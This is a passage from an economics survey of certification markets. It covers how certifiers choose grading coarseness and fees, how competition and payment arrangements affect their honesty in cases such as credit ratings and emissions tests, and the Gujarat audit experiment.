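The certifier's revenue also depends on how suspicious buyers are. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game were not suspicious enough of silence. If half of the buyers in the 0-to-100 example value an uncertified product at 50 and the rest value it at 0, it sells for 25, so the certifier can charge only 25 for an empty certificate. If all buyers are trusting, the empty certificate is worthless, and the certifier earns more by revealing more. Its best pass/fail standard is then 50. Products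 that pass sell for 75, which is 25 more than uncertified ones, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller.

The argument is stronger when some products are harmful. Half of the sellers then do not apply, so buyers can learn from experience what uncertified products are like. The certificate would also be valuable even if buyers expected nobody to apply. A product that passed would be worth 50 on average because its value was above 0, while an uncertified product would sell for nothing, so a fee just under 50 would still attract sellers.

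### A certifier that wants a guarantee

Ali and colleagues ask how much a certifier can be sure of earning in any equilibrium. In their model, the owner of an asset knows no more about its value than buyers do. The owner can pay the certifier to test the asset, see the score privately, and then decide whether to publish it. Buyers cannot tell whether an owner who publishes nothing has skipped the test or hidden a bad score. The certifier can charge for the test, for publishing the score, or both.

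Buyers value the asset correctly on average whether or not it is tested, so the owner expects the same price either way and loses any fees by testing. If buyers could see that an owner had skipped the test, they would think no worse of the asset, because the owner knew no more than they did. They would pay the average value, and the certifier would earn nothing.

Buyers cannot see whether an owner has taken the test, so an owner can test in secret and hide a bad score. That option led firms to test under voluntary disclosure in the earlier example. If the fees are low enough, an owner will pay for the test even when buyers expect no tests, so buyers distrust anyone who publishes nothing.

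Ali and colleagues work through an example in which an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 (on the scale used here). Suppose the test is exact and free, and the certifier charges 100 to publish the score. In one equilibrium, every owner with a score of 100 publishes it, because buyers pay nothing for an asset without a score. The certifier then earns 50 on average, which is the whole surplus. But in another equilibrium nobody publishes, so buyers pay 50 for an asset without a score, and no owner will pay 100 to raise the price from 50 to 100.

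To rule out this second outcome, the certifier has to charge slightly less than 50. An owner with a score of 100 will then publish it even if buyers would pay 50 for an asset without a score. Half of the assets score 100, so the certifier is guaranteed an average of about 25 per asset.

The certifier can raise this guarantee by making the test less accurate. Suppose that a worthless asset has a one-in-nine chance of scoring 75 instead of 0, and a valuable one has a one-in-three chance of scoring 75 instead of 100. Three-quarters of the assets that score 75 are then valuable, so the score equals their average value. Owners with scores of 75 or 100 pay to publish. They make up five-ninths of all owners, instead of half, and the guarantee rises to 27.8.

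If the certifier gave a score of 75 to more of the worthless assets, there would be a new equilibrium in which owners with that score did not publish it. So many assets without a published score would then have a 75 that buyers would pay more than 25 for one. An owner who paid nearly 50 to publish a 75 would keep only about 25, and so would do better not to publish.

Adding more intermediate scores raises the guarantee further. The best test has a continuous range of passing scores, from 50 to 100. Valuable assets always score in this range. Worthless assets score 0 about 74% of the time and otherwise pass, and buyers cannot tell the ones that pass from valuable assets. The frequency of passing scores rises exponentially from 50 to 100, which rules out any equilibrium in which owners hide some of these scores.

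| Test | Owners who pay to publish | Guaranteed revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50% | 25 |
| Scores of 0, 75 and 100 | 56% | 27.8 |
| Continuous range of passing scores | 63% | 31.6 |

The fee for publishing is slightly under 50 in every row, and the test is free. Ali and colleagues prove that the best guarantee involves a fee for publishing, whatever the spread of values. If values lie between 0 and 100 and average 50, the guarantee is never more than 31.6. They also show that any test and fees that give the certifier nearly the whole surplus in one equilibrium give it almost nothing in another.

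These figures and Lizzeri's can both be right, because the two models describe different sellers. In Lizzeri's model, sellers know their quality and buyers can see who has not sought certification, so not seeking it can count against a seller. Ali and colleagues' assumptions are probably more realistic for products such as complex securities or municipal bonds, where the issuer may have no special ability to judge the risk. Credit rating agencies often give an issuer an informal preliminary rating and typically collect the full fee only if the issuer publishes it. In Ali and colleagues' model, this arrangement makes it hard for an issuer to avoid seeking a rating.

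Pass/fail certificates return if the certifier can charge only for the test. When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, Ali and colleagues' result implies a test that separates products above 50 from those below. An owner who expects buyers to pay 50 for an untested product has an even chance of raising the price to 75, so the test is worth 12.5 and the certifier can be sure of charging just under that. The passing standard is average quality, much higher than the minimal standard in Lizzeri's model. An exact test would guarantee the same revenue, so in this case the certifier loses nothing by revealing exact quality.

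### Beyond pass or fail

A monopoly certifier often does best to provide less information than it could, but the form this takes varies with the market, so pass or fail is not a general prediction. Weksler cites work by Peyrache and Quesada in which the certifier discloses part of what it knows when buyers dislike risk or sellers compete. Buyers who dislike risk pay less for a product of uncertain quality, which probably explains why some information becomes worth selling. Weksler also describes a 2009 model by Faure-Grimaud and co-authors in which the certifier discloses everything it knows. In that model, sellers only partly know their own quality, and the certifier's contract must be proof against renegotiation.

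Celik and Strausz distinguish between information that sellers already have and information that only a test could discover. In their main example, a seller knows the chance that its product is good, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Buyers want more of a product that they think is good, so better information leads them to buy more suitable amounts. The market would produce a surplus of 50 with full information, but it produces 25 with none. The certifier can take all 25 by selling a certificate that reveals nothing.

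The certifier can earn more by selling the same empty certificate at different prices and letting buyers see what each seller paid. A seller with an 80% chance of having a good product pays 64, and buyers who see this conclude that the chance is 80% and spend 64 on the product. A seller with a 50% chance pays 25 and receives 25. Every seller breaks even whichever price it chooses, so none has a reason to misrepresent its chance. Buyers learn everything the sellers know, and the surplus rises to 33, all of which goes to the certifier.

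In this example the certifier earns the most by running no tests, even though perfect tests would cost it nothing and would raise the surplus to 50. If it sold an informative test to weaker sellers, it would have to let stronger sellers keep more money, because they could buy the same test and expect better results. In other versions of the model the certifier does some testing, but testing every seller's product perfectly is never its most profitable choice. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should concentrate on getting certifiers to find out more, since a monopoly certifier already has a reason to reveal what sellers know.

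## What leads certifiers to reveal more or less

In the example where quality runs from 0 to 100, a monopoly certifier can charge 50 for a certificate that reveals nothing, because buyers assume a seller without one is the worst type. This result depends on sellers having no other certifier, quality being fixed before the certifier arrives, and the certifier wanting only revenue. When one of these assumptions changes, buyers usually learn more, though often not everything.

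### Rival certifiers

Suppose a second certifier enters and offers to publish exact quality for a fee of 10. A type-80 seller with the empty certificate sells for 50 and pays 50, so it keeps nothing. If it switches, it sells for 80 and keeps 70. Every seller above 10 gains by switching, and the sellers below 10 will stop paying 50.

The first certifier could cut its fee, but even a free certificate would lose customers if it revealed nothing. All products would sell for 50, so a type-100 seller would pay the rival almost 50 to prove its quality. Similarly, if a grade covers a range of qualities, a rival can win the best sellers in the group by publishing their exact quality, and the rest of the group then unravels. The process ends when certifiers publish exact quality and charge no more than the test costs them.

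Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can, but need not, lead to full revelation. If each test costs the certifier 10, competition cannot push the fee below 10 for long, and sellers of types below 20 still do not get tested. Dranove and Jin add that several certifiers will not provide full information unless competition is perfect, because noisy grades earn them more from low-quality sellers. For example, a type-30 seller gains little from proof that it is a 30, but it may pay a high fee for a grade it shares with type-60 sellers.

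Certifiers can also avoid competing directly by setting different standards. In *Oligopolistic Certification* (Hvide, 2009), weaker sellers choose an easy test and stronger sellers pay more for a hard one. Suppose one certifier passes products with quality above 33 and another passes those above 67. If sellers take the hardest test they can pass, buyers can sort products into three groups, worth about 17, 50 and 83 on average. A seller that barely passes the hard test gets 83 instead of 50, so the hard test can cost up to 33 more than the easy one. Buyers learn more from the two pass/fail certificates together than from either alone.

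Hvide and Heifetz, in *Free-entry equilibrium in a market for certifiers*, predict the same sorting when new certifiers can enter freely, and report support for it in the market for MBA education. With enough different standards, pass/fail certificates could reveal almost everything about a firm's quality. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, describe a model by Lerner and Tirole with a continuous range of standards, in which each firm reveals its exact quality by picking the hardest standard it can meet.

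More certifiers do not necessarily mean lower fees, either. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) sketches an argument for this. If buyers expect a seller to show several reports, a seller that buys fewer looks weak, so it can't easily save money by choosing only the cheapest certifier. The paper does not fully model competition between certifiers.

Like a rival certifier, buyers' own knowledge can lead a certifier to reveal more. *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* (Guerra, 2001) models buyers who already have a rough estimate of each seller's quality, and finds that a monopoly certifier then has a reason to publish ordered grades, like hotel stars or bond ratings. This is probably because a seller that already looks good has less to lose by going uncertified, so the certifier has to offer it more than a certificate that carries no information.

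All of these certifiers report honestly. Whether rivalry also makes them lenient is a separate matter.

### Quality that sellers choose

A certifier can earn money from an empty certificate only if some products are already good. Suppose instead that each producer decides how much to spend on quality. Its product will be worth either 100 or 0, and a p percent chance of a good product costs p²/100, so a 25% chance costs 6.25 and a 50% chance costs 25. This is a numerical version of a model in Pollrich and Wagner (2013), *Informational opacity and honest certification*.

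Without a certifier, good and bad products sell for the same price, so producers gain nothing by investing in quality and don't do it. Every product is then worthless, and buyers pay nothing. A certificate that reveals nothing would not change this, so nobody would pay for it. The certifier therefore has to give buyers some information to earn anything.

If buyers could see quality for free, each extra percentage point in the chance of making a good product would add 1 to a producer's expected revenue. Producers would keep spending to raise that chance until the next point cost 1, which happens at 50%. A monopoly certifier that reports quality exactly will charge a fee, and only producers of good products will pay it, because proof that a product is worthless doesn't help its seller. The fee therefore reduces the reward for making a good product. At a fee of 50, a good product earns its producer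 50 instead of 100, so producers stop spending when the chance reaches 25%. The certifier collects 50 from a quarter of them, or 12.5 per producer, compared with 12 at a fee of 40 or 60.

| What buyers can learn | Chance that a product is good | Value created per producer, after production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Exact quality, from a monopoly certifier charging 50 | 25% | 18.75 |
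| Exact quality, for free | 50% | 25 |

*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) reaches the same conclusion in a richer model. The certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. An earlier version, *A monopolistic market for certification* (Albano and Lizzeri, 1997), compares this outcome to a market with a single powerful buyer. In the example, a sole buyer who offered producers 50 for each good product would keep the other 50, and would also get good products a quarter of the time. Like the certifier, this buyer settles for fewer good products to keep more from each one.

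Albano and Lizzeri find that the certifier can reach its best outcome in many ways, from full disclosure to partial and noisy disclosure. Suppose it charges every producer 12.5 and issues two certificates, gold and silver. Good products get gold four times in seven, at random, and silver otherwise. Bad products always get silver. Silver products then sell for 12.5, so the producer of a bad product only recovers the fee, while the producer of a good one keeps 50 on average after paying it. Producers invest as much as before and the certifier again earns 12.5 from each, but buyers know less about most of the products they buy. Investment doesn't change because it depends on how much more a producer keeps when its product is good, and the certifier can create the same difference with an exact report or a vague one.

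Dranove and Jin link how much a certifier reveals to how it charges. In their account of Albano and Lizzeri's model, a certifier that can vary its fee with quality may reveal everything, while one limited to a flat fee can earn the same profit with noisy grades. Firms underinvest in quality either way, so a rule that changed only the form of the fee would not fix the problem.

The certifier also has to commit to its grading rule before producers invest. If it could change its terms afterwards, it would charge nearly 100 to prove that a product was good, because producers would already have spent their money on quality. Producers who expected this would not invest.

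### A certifier that wants to inform buyers

Many certifiers are not trying to maximize profit. Of 363 environmental and social labeling schemes that Harbaugh and Rasmusen counted, non-profit organizations ran 209 and for-profit firms ran 42. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that a non-profit that has measured a product exactly may inform buyers better by withholding some of the result than by publishing all of it.

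Sellers in the model know their own quality and must spend money or time to get certified, for example on a fee that covers the certifier's expenses or on preparation. The certifier wants buyers to estimate quality as accurately as possible, so it tries to minimize the error variance, which is the average squared difference between a product's quality and buyers' estimate of it. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers know nothing about individual products, they estimate 50 for every product and the error variance is about 833.

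Suppose certification costs 45. With exact grades, only sellers above 90 apply, because the cutoff is twice the cost. Buyers then know the exact quality of the top tenth of products but can only estimate the rest at their average, 45. The error variance is about 608, so exact grades for a few products remove only about a quarter of the uncertainty.

If the certifier instead reports only whether quality is above 50, products that pass are worth 75 on average and the rest 25. Passing raises a seller's price by 50, which is more than the cost of 45, so every seller in the top half applies. A seller with quality 60 would have kept only 15 after paying for an exact grade, so it would have stayed away, but with a pass it keeps 30. Buyers no longer know any product's quality exactly, but the variance of their errors falls to about 208.

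An "honors" scheme does better still. It publishes exact quality above 90 and gives a plain pass to products between 45 and 90. Passing products are worth 67.5 on average and uncertified ones 22.5, so a pass is worth exactly the 45 it costs.

| Scheme | Who applies at a cost of 45 | Error variance | Who applies at a cost of 10 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certification | nobody | 833 | nobody | 833 |
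| Exact grades | above 90 | 608 | above 20 | 7 |
| Pass mark at 50 | above 50 | 208 | above 50 | 208 |
| Honors | above 45 | 152 | above 10 | 2 |

At a cost of 10, exact grades are far more informative than a pass mark at 50, because most sellers will pay for them. The two schemes are equally informative at a cost of about 31. But honors is more informative than exact grades at either cost, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that some coarseness always helps when certification is costly, whatever the distribution of quality. If the certifier adds a narrow pass grade just below the exact grades, the sellers who get it are nearly alike, so buyers lose almost no information from grouping them together. But these sellers leave the large uncertified group, and buyers can then estimate the quality of both groups more accurately.

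The best scheme is always either honors or pass/fail. When quality is evenly spread, the certifier can add exact grades at the top without losing applicants. When most products are poor and certification is expensive, pass/fail can be better, because removing the best products from the pass grade makes it less valuable to the others. If most products are good, exact grades may attract nobody. In one of Harbaugh and Rasmusen's examples, rescaled to 100, exact grading attracts no applicants once the cost exceeds about 33, while pass/fail still attracts some at costs up to 67.

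Certifiers may need more grades when buyers already expect more from some firms than from others. The LEED scheme for the environmental impact of buildings has four levels, from Certified to Platinum. A Silver rating might impress people if the builder has a bad reputation, but add little for a builder with a good one. Several levels give both builders a reason to apply.

American energy labels show that how much a certifier reveals can depend on whether participation is voluntary. Energy Star is voluntary. A third party measures how much energy a product uses, but the label shows only that the product meets the standard. The Federal Trade Commission's EnergyGuide label is compulsory for large appliances, and it shows their energy use and expected operating cost. A maker of a mediocre refrigerator can avoid Energy Star but not EnergyGuide, so EnergyGuide's designers did not need to attract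 such makers with a flattering category.

The same contrast appears across other labels. Among 174 voluntary labels from OECD countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels. All five of the compulsory labels they found had fine or exact grades. Five compulsory labels is a small sample, and they acknowledge that governments may be more likely to make a label compulsory when the quality is easy to measure. Product review sites, which don't need a manufacturer's permission to test a camera, also tend to publish detailed scores.

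A pass/fail label therefore does not show that a certifier is exploiting sellers. The level of the standard is better evidence. In the 0-to-100 example, a profit-maximizing monopolist sets the standard near 0, which leaves buyers almost as uncertain as before, while a certifier trying to inform buyers sets it at 50. However, Harbaugh and Rasmusen do not model how grades affect investment in quality. A pass mark at 50 gives a type-45 firm a strong reason to improve and a type-60 firm none, and firms might respond by bunching just above the mark, as restaurant scores did in Los Angeles.

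### Tests that tell sellers something new

Unlike the sellers discussed so far, who knew their own quality and needed the certifier only to help prove it, someone selling a used car may learn about its tire wear or emissions from the inspection. Celik and Strausz found that a monopoly certifier restricts such testing. When information about quality is moderately valuable, the certifier restricts it mainly for sellers who are less likely to have a good product. When the information is very valuable, the sellers most likely to have a good product get tests that reveal quality perfectly.

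Like Ali and colleagues, Asseyer and Weksler study sellers who initially know no more than buyers and can test in secret and hide a bad result. They add the assumptions that an unsold asset is worth something to its owner, and more if its quality is high, and that each test costs the certifier at least a little.

Suppose buyers value an asset at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the owner would get half that value by keeping it. Before any test, the asset is worth 50 to buyers and 25 to its owner on average, so the average gain from trade is 25. If the certifier offers an exact test, its most profitable fee is about 28, and eight in nine owners buy the test. Those whose result is below 25 hide it and sell alongside the owners who never tested. These two groups make up a third of the market, and their assets sell for 25, their average value to buyers.

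An owner will pay 28 for the test because a bad result can be hidden. Three times in four the result is above 25, and the owner publishes it and sells for 62.5 on average. Otherwise the owner hides the result and gets 25. The owner therefore gets about 53 on average, roughly 28 more than the 25 from skipping the test. If every owner tested, buyers would pay nothing for an asset without a certificate, so the option to hide a bad result would be worthless. Owners would then pay no more than 25 for the test.

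The certifier collects the whole gain from trade, 25 per owner in the market, at either fee. It prefers the higher fee because it then runs fewer tests. If a test costs it 9, its profit per owner is 17 when eight in nine owners test and 16 when all of them do. The certifier therefore chooses a price that leaves some owners uninformed, which allows owners with bad results to stay silent and pass as uninformed. Dye assumed this situation when he explained why firms stay silent.

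Suppose a regulator designs the test but the certifier still sets the fee. The regulator could require the certifier to report exact values above 50 and only "below 50" otherwise. An asset graded "below 50" is worth 25 on average, so buyers will pay at least 25 even for an asset without a certificate. The option to hide a bad result is now worth nothing, and the certifier earns the most by charging 25 and selling to everyone.

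| | Exact test | Exact above 50 only |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's best fee | 28 | 25 |
| Owners who take the test | 8 in 9 | all |
| Certifier's revenue per owner in the market | 25 | 25 |
| Error variance of buyers' estimates | 208 | 104 |

Buyers are better informed even though the test is less precise. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's coarse grades attract sellers who would otherwise find certification too expensive, whereas the coarser test here changes the fee the certifier wants to charge. A regulator that could also cap the fee at 25 could do even better in this example, since every owner might then take the exact test and buyers could learn everything.

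Asseyer and Weksler point to some markets that fit their theory. Credit rating agencies, which design their own scales, use about 20 grades, and only about half of American municipal bonds have a rating. ISO 9001, a quality management standard written by a non-profit body, is pass/fail. Energy Star has three outcomes, because some certified products are also named "Most Efficient", and it covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. These facts could have other explanations. Ratings may cost more than small municipalities can justify, and a label that almost every dishwasher carries may have an easy standard, in which case buyers would learn little from it.

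In Asseyer and Weksler's basic model, giving buyers more information does not benefit society, because every asset is sold whatever buyers know. Asseyer and Weksler expect information to be more valuable where it affects sellers' investment or what buyers do with the asset.

Celik and Strausz want certifiers to find out more, while Asseyer and Weksler recommend a less precise test. Their advice to regulators differs partly because Celik and Strausz's certifier publishes every result. Sellers cannot hide a bad one, so a better test informs buyers directly. When sellers can hide results, a regulator also has to consider how the test's precision affects its price and the number of sellers who take it.

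### When every seller must take part

If the law requires every seller to get certified and publish the result, the certifier no longer needs to attract sellers. Exact grades then reduce the error variance to 0 whatever certification costs, while a pass mark at 50 leaves it at 208. The regulator in Asseyer and Weksler's example would therefore have no reason to make the test less precise under such a law.

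When certification costs 45, the honors scheme leaves an error variance of 152, and 55% of sellers pay for it. A compulsory exact scheme removes that error but makes every seller pay, including those whose products are worth less than the certificate costs. Compulsion also strengthens a profit-seeking monopoly certifier, because sellers can then refuse an expensive or uninformative certificate only by leaving the market. The law would therefore have to specify what the certifier must examine and publish, and probably limit what it may charge.

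Another reason for coarse grades is that detailed results can be harmful to publish, even when every firm has to submit to the test. A report on exactly how a lock failed would help burglars, and exact measurements of a new product might help competitors copy it, while a pass reveals much less to either.

Another reason to use coarse grades is that they can be easier to compare across certifiers. If two laboratories often differ by five points when they test the same product, a buyer who sees a 71 from one and a 74 from the other cannot tell which product is better. The laboratories will usually agree on whether a product is above 50, though a product close to 50 could pass at one and fail at the other. Harbaugh and Rasmusen mention further reasons from earlier research: fine grading may cost more, too much detail can overwhelm readers, and a coarse report can be more credible than an exact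 one when people doubt the certifier's honesty.

Secrecy and comparability are reasons to limit what a certifier publishes, but not what it measures. A law could require certifiers to measure quality exactly, report the full results to a regulator in confidence and publish only a grade.

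## How payment and competition affect a certifier's honesty

In the models so far, certifiers always follow the disclosure rule they announce, but a real certifier may be tempted to break it. Economists call it *capture* when a certifier reports falsely or leniently in exchange for payment or future business. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which certified Enron's false accounts. Andersen got no cash bribe but allegedly received lucrative extra contracts from Enron. He also cites the German government's 2002 recall of meat from 26,000 cattle, which happened because a laboratory had cut corners on 40,000 tests for mad cow disease.

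### A bribe now or fees later

Strausz treats capture as the certifier's choice between taking a bribe today and earning fees from honest reports in the future. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a new seller arrives each period. The certifier offers to report exact quality for a fee. Buyers discover a product's true quality once they use it, and if they catch the certifier in a false report, they never trust it again.

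At a fee of 25, sellers above 50 buy an honest certificate and the rest sell for 25. A seller in the lower half could get 100 with a false certificate, so the seller would pay a bribe of up to 75. An honest certifier earns 12.5 per period on average, so the largest bribe equals six periods of honest income. If the interest rate is 10% per period, an income of 12.5 in every future period is worth 125 today, and the certifier refuses the bribe. At 20%, the same income is worth only 62.5, and the certifier accepts. The certifier is indifferent at about 17%.

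A low fee makes honesty harder to sustain. A certifier that charges 5 earns 4.5 per period. At an interest rate of 10%, that income stream is worth 45, less than the 95 a bad seller would pay for a false certificate. Buyers who understand this will not trust the certifier, even if its tests cost nothing to run. The lowest credible fee at that interest rate is about 12.

Strausz found that honesty may require a fee above the one that maximizes a monopolist's profit. At a fee of 29 instead of 25, fewer sellers get certified, so the uncertified group contains better products and sells for 29. Bad sellers then gain less from a false certificate, and the largest bribe they would pay falls from 75 to 71. The certifier's income from honest certification falls only from 12.5 to 12.2. The effect in this example is small, raising the break-even interest rate from 16.7% to 17.2%.

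Sharing the market has a much larger effect. Suppose two certifiers each charge 25 and serve half the sellers. Each expects to earn 6.25 per period, which is worth 62.5 at an interest rate of 10%. This is less than the 75 that a bad seller still offers as a bribe, so both would take it, although a monopolist would refuse. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, because in his model price competition pushes the fee down to the lowest credible level, at which only a certifier that serves the whole market can stay honest.

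The same reasoning explains why sellers use outside certifiers instead of relying on their own reputations. If ten sellers take turns, each must wait ten periods for its next sale. A seller can be trusted to describe its own product only if the interest rate is below about 4% per period. A certifier that works for all ten can stay honest at rates up to 17%, because if it took a bribe from one, it would lose the business of all ten.

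Strausz used this argument to question part of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal. Consulting contracts can serve as disguised bribes, but they are also income an auditor may lose if caught lying. Removing them could therefore make capture more likely.

The argument assumes that buyers always discover a false report. If they discovered only half of them, the expected loss from taking a bribe at a 10% interest rate would fall from 125 to 62.5, and even the monopolist would accept a bribe of 75. This assumption is a serious weakness when the certificate concerns a rare disaster, because a false certificate might go unnoticed for decades.

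A certifier can also make itself harder to bribe by reporting less precisely. With the earlier pass mark of 50 and fee of 50, a pass raises a product's price by 50, so a failing seller would pay at most 50 for a false pass. The certifier earns 25 per period honestly, so the largest bribe equals two periods of honest income instead of six. Pollrich and Wagner found that a certifier that puts too little weight on future income can be credible only if its reports are imprecise. They warn that banning imprecise reports could end certification in markets where certifiers earn little from a good reputation.

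### Shopping for a favorable report

A seller that can choose among certifiers may be able to get a good report without bribery. It can hire the certifier it expects to be most favorable, or get several reports and publish the best. This is called *auditor shopping*, or *ratings shopping* when the certifiers are credit rating agencies.

Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that when sellers shop for ratings, published ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest and right on average. Suppose an asset is worth 50, and each agency independently rates it 40 or 60 with equal odds. A seller that gets two ratings and publishes the higher one will publish a 60 three times in four, so the published rating averages 55. With a third agency, the average rises to 57.5. If each agency's error were 2 points instead of 10, the average with two ratings would be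 51.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's account, issuers (the firms that sell the securities) gain from shopping for ratings only when assets are complex enough for agencies to disagree. This could explain why ratings became inflated shortly before the financial crisis of 2007–09, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s.

Buyers can correct for shopping if they know how many ratings a seller obtained. If they see a single 60 and know that the seller has two ratings, they can infer that the hidden one is a 40 and estimate the asset's value at 50. But buyers usually do not know how many ratings there are. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, as saying that the market doesn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

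Bolton and colleagues model both ratings shopping and dishonest ratings. An agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating, which the issuer pays for only if it decides to publish it. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns a fee only if it proposes a good one. It inflates the rating if the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. Some investors understand these incentives, and others take ratings at face value. Inflation is more likely when more investors are trusting. It is also more likely when defaults are rare, as in a boom, because false ratings are then less likely to be discovered.

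In this model, two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one. The second agency can give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating and sell to trusting investors at too high a price. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings, so the case for monopoly depends on the monopolist being honest. A monopolist may also reveal very little, as in Lizzeri's model, so a regulator may have to choose between competing certifiers that reveal more and a monopolist with a stronger reason to tell the truth.

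### Competition in credit ratings and emissions tests

Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds when a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) finds that as Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to bond yields, and became worse at predicting default. The higher ratings therefore probably did not reflect safer companies.

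Bolton and colleagues point out that Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every rated corporate bond, so issuers have little room to shop for ratings. Leniency is a more likely explanation than shopping. Agencies with a smaller share of future business have less to lose from a damaged reputation, as in Strausz's model. But Fitch did not enter different parts of the market at random, so other changes might have contributed.

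Studies of securities backed by pools of loans suggest that the prospect of future business influences ratings. Large issuers bring an agency more work. He, Qian and Strahan, cited by Bolton and colleagues, found that mortgage-backed securities from large issuers later lost more value than those from small issuers if they were sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Faltin-Traeger found that an agency that had rated a deal more highly than its rival was more likely to be hired for the issuer's next deal.

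Vehicle emissions tests are much simpler than credit ratings, but many garages have the same incentive to please customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more local competitors passed vehicles at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. The study was observational, but the loss of these customers is consistent with drivers seeking out garages that will pass their vehicles.

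Drivers have little reason to object to a lenient emissions test, because other people breathe most of the pollution. A garage therefore need not worry that leniency will drive customers away, and a reputation for it may even attract them. Strausz's argument that reputation keeps certifiers honest holds only if the people who choose the certifier, or those whose opinion affects its income, want the truth.

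### When buyers pay

Having buyers pay the certifier could encourage honesty, since buyers want to know about bad products. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) found that this has a disadvantage even when certifiers are always honest. If sellers pay, buyers can infer from a missing certificate that the product is probably not good, because a seller with a good product would have bought one, but if buyers pay, a missing certificate shows only that nobody ordered a test.

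In a model where quality is either high or low and high quality costs more to produce, the outcome depends on who pays for certification. When sellers pay, only high-quality sellers get certified, so buyers can tell each product's quality by whether it has a certificate. When buyers pay, a high-quality seller asks a high price, and a low-quality seller sometimes asks the same price, hoping the buyer won't check. Buyers order a test only some of the time, so some remain uninformed.

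A certifier paid by buyers also profits from their uncertainty. Suppose a good product is worth 100, a bad one is worth 20 and the asking price is 60. If half of products are good, buying without a test gains the buyer nothing on average. With a test, the buyer purchases only good products and gains 40 half the time, so the test is worth 20. If nine products in ten are good, buying without a test already gains 32 on average. A test raises this to 36, so it is worth only 4. Stahl and Strausz found that the certifier sets its fee so that sellers behave in the way that leaves buyers most uncertain.

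In Stahl and Strausz's model, the certifier earns more when sellers pay, which is consistent with most commercial certifiers charging sellers. Stahl and Strausz acknowledge that payment by buyers may be better if a subsidy keeps the price of certification below its cost. They leave capture out of the model, and note that a seller of a bad product would want to bribe the certifier whether the buyer or the seller had ordered the test.

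Changing who pays may affect how lenient a certifier is. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors order ratings reduces the bias from ratings shopping, but warn that the market for information could collapse. One likely reason is that investors can learn a rating from others without paying for it.

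### What up-front fees leave in place

Another reform still has the seller pay, but the fee no longer depends on the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay for the initial analysis before they saw a rating. The agency then keeps the fee even if it gives a low rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still hide a low rating and publish a higher one from another agency. If the law also requires agencies to publish every rating an issuer has paid for, the result is the best outcome possible in the model.

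The model leaves out repeat business, which Bolton and colleagues acknowledge could restore the temptation to inflate ratings. Suppose an agency collects 10 up front for each rating, and a satisfied client returns every year. At an interest rate of 10%, that client's future fees are worth 100 today. If the agency gives a low rating, it keeps this year's 10 but can lose the 100. This risk was large in the mortgage securities market, because 12 firms arranged about 80% of the subprime deals in a sample that the Securities and Exchange Commission examined.

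Up-front payment can also lead to careless work. If nobody can observe how thoroughly an agency investigates, it may do as little as possible once it has the money. Issuers who expect this have no reason to hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators also oversee rating methods.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

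The system limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could decertify those who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

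- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers revisited a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

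Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old rules, which showed how often auditors there reported falsely. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while the engineers found readings in that range at only 19%. Restaurant scores in Los Angeles bunched at a cutoff in a similar way, but the researchers there had no second measurement with which to check whether the scores were false.

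The new rules removed most of the false reports. Across all the pollutants, the results were approximately as follows.

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Some audit firms inspected plants under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The result therefore does not seem to be due to more honest auditors choosing to work under the new rules.

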